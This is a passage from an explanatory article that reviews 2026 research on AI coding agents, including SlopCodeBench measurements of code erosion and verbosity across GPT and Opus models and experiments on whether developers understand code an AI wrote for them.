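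This is the best evidence so far that agents don't quickly ruin a program's architecture. To reconcile it with the Cursor study, Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code inside each part of a program but keep to the boundaries between parts, though they haven't tested this. The projects were also more than six years old on average, so people had set those boundaries long before they started using agents. Larsen and Moghaddam say the result may differ in new projects, where agents influence the design from the start, as they did in VibeTunnel and OpenClaw.

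Like OpenAI's linter, Arcan would miss the copy on the bulk-order page. Nor can it judge whether a program's parts suit its purpose.

### What happens when agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on new programs. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for 196 steps in all. An agent writes a program for the first step, then has to extend its own code for each new requirement. It keeps the code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. The next step adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that designed its first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite.

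The researchers wanted to know whether agents keep adding to functions that are already too complicated. They first calculated a "mass" for every function:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each decision. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the bakery's program has one pricing function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 2. The pricing function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small functions together have a mass of 10 × (2 × √25) = 100. Erosion is therefore 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67.

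The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. These are the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models, with 473 public Python projects for comparison:

| Code from | Steps with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
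| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Public projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Steinberger was using GPT-5.2-Codex when he wrote his post. OpenAI's later models wrote much tidier code, which supports the view that the problem will shrink as models improve. Anthropic's later models didn't, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better structure.

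The pass rates understate the agents' performance because a step counts only if the agent passes every test, including those from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of core functions at about two thirds of the steps.

Across all the models, erosion increased during 77 percent of the runs. It also increased in 53 percent of the public projects' histories, but more slowly. In one problem, Opus 4.7 gradually expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options and never moved the shared part into one place.

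Better instructions improved the code at the start, but for most models it still got worse from step to step at about the same rate. When the instructions listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the public projects. But the model also passed every test at 9.2 percent of steps instead of 14.8.

Steinberger says he asks for a refactor after almost every feature, but nobody does this in the benchmark. The results therefore show what agents do when left alone and provide little evidence of how well his habit works. The comparison with the public projects is also rough, because their developers were writing different programs.

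The paper covers 15 models but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 still led the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* in June 2026.

### Do people understand code they delegate?

Two experiments bear on Steinberger's advice that beginners learn by questioning an AI about existing code, though neither is about architecture.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers did two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and then took a quiz. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant, while the rest had only documentation and web search. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished the tasks about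 two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

Engineers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65 percent or more, InfoQ reports, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. That partly supports Steinberger's advice to ask questions. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. According to The Decoder, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model much older than the ones Steinberger was using in December.

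In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur and colleagues had 54 people build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web, either with an agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that only gave advice. The agent's users completed the task more accurately but did substantially worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to extend the program without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot's users, despite starting from more accurate code.

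Among participants who used the agent, novices produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, which is a reason to doubt that a beginner could get Steinberger's results by copying his method. Participants also understood more when the agent had written simpler code, so simple code may help even a developer who only glances at it.

A tic-tac-toe program is much smaller than OpenClaw, and the participants had just seen the agent write it. Research on this question is also new. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a review of 95 earlier experiments on understanding code found none that tested people on code they had written themselves.

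### The nearest test of Steinberger's claim

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) addresses a problem close to Steinberger's, which is how a developer can keep understanding a program as an agent changes it. It gives the developer a diagram of the program to inspect and edit. Steinberger has no such diagram, and his main warning signs are a slow job and a failed first attempt.

Orlanski and colleagues provide some evidence on those two signs. They calculated how closely a program's erosion at one step correlated with the agent's results at the next, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with passing the next tests, so agents failed hardly any more often when the code was badly eroded. Its correlation with the cost of the next step, a rough stand-in for time, was 0.167. Cost was even less correlated with the share of duplicated code (0.114), but much more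 correlated with the length of the program (0.502).

The correlation of 0.167 between erosion and cost is weak. If both followed a bell curve, an agent working on a program from the more eroded half would have a next step that cost more than the median about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For a program from the longer half, the figure would be 67 percent. High cost is therefore a better sign that a program is long than that it is badly built.

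These figures don't refute Steinberger. They mix easy and hard steps, whereas he compares each job with how long he thinks it should take, so a delay could be more informative in his case. Also, erosion measures overgrown functions, and a program with small, neat functions can still be badly divided.
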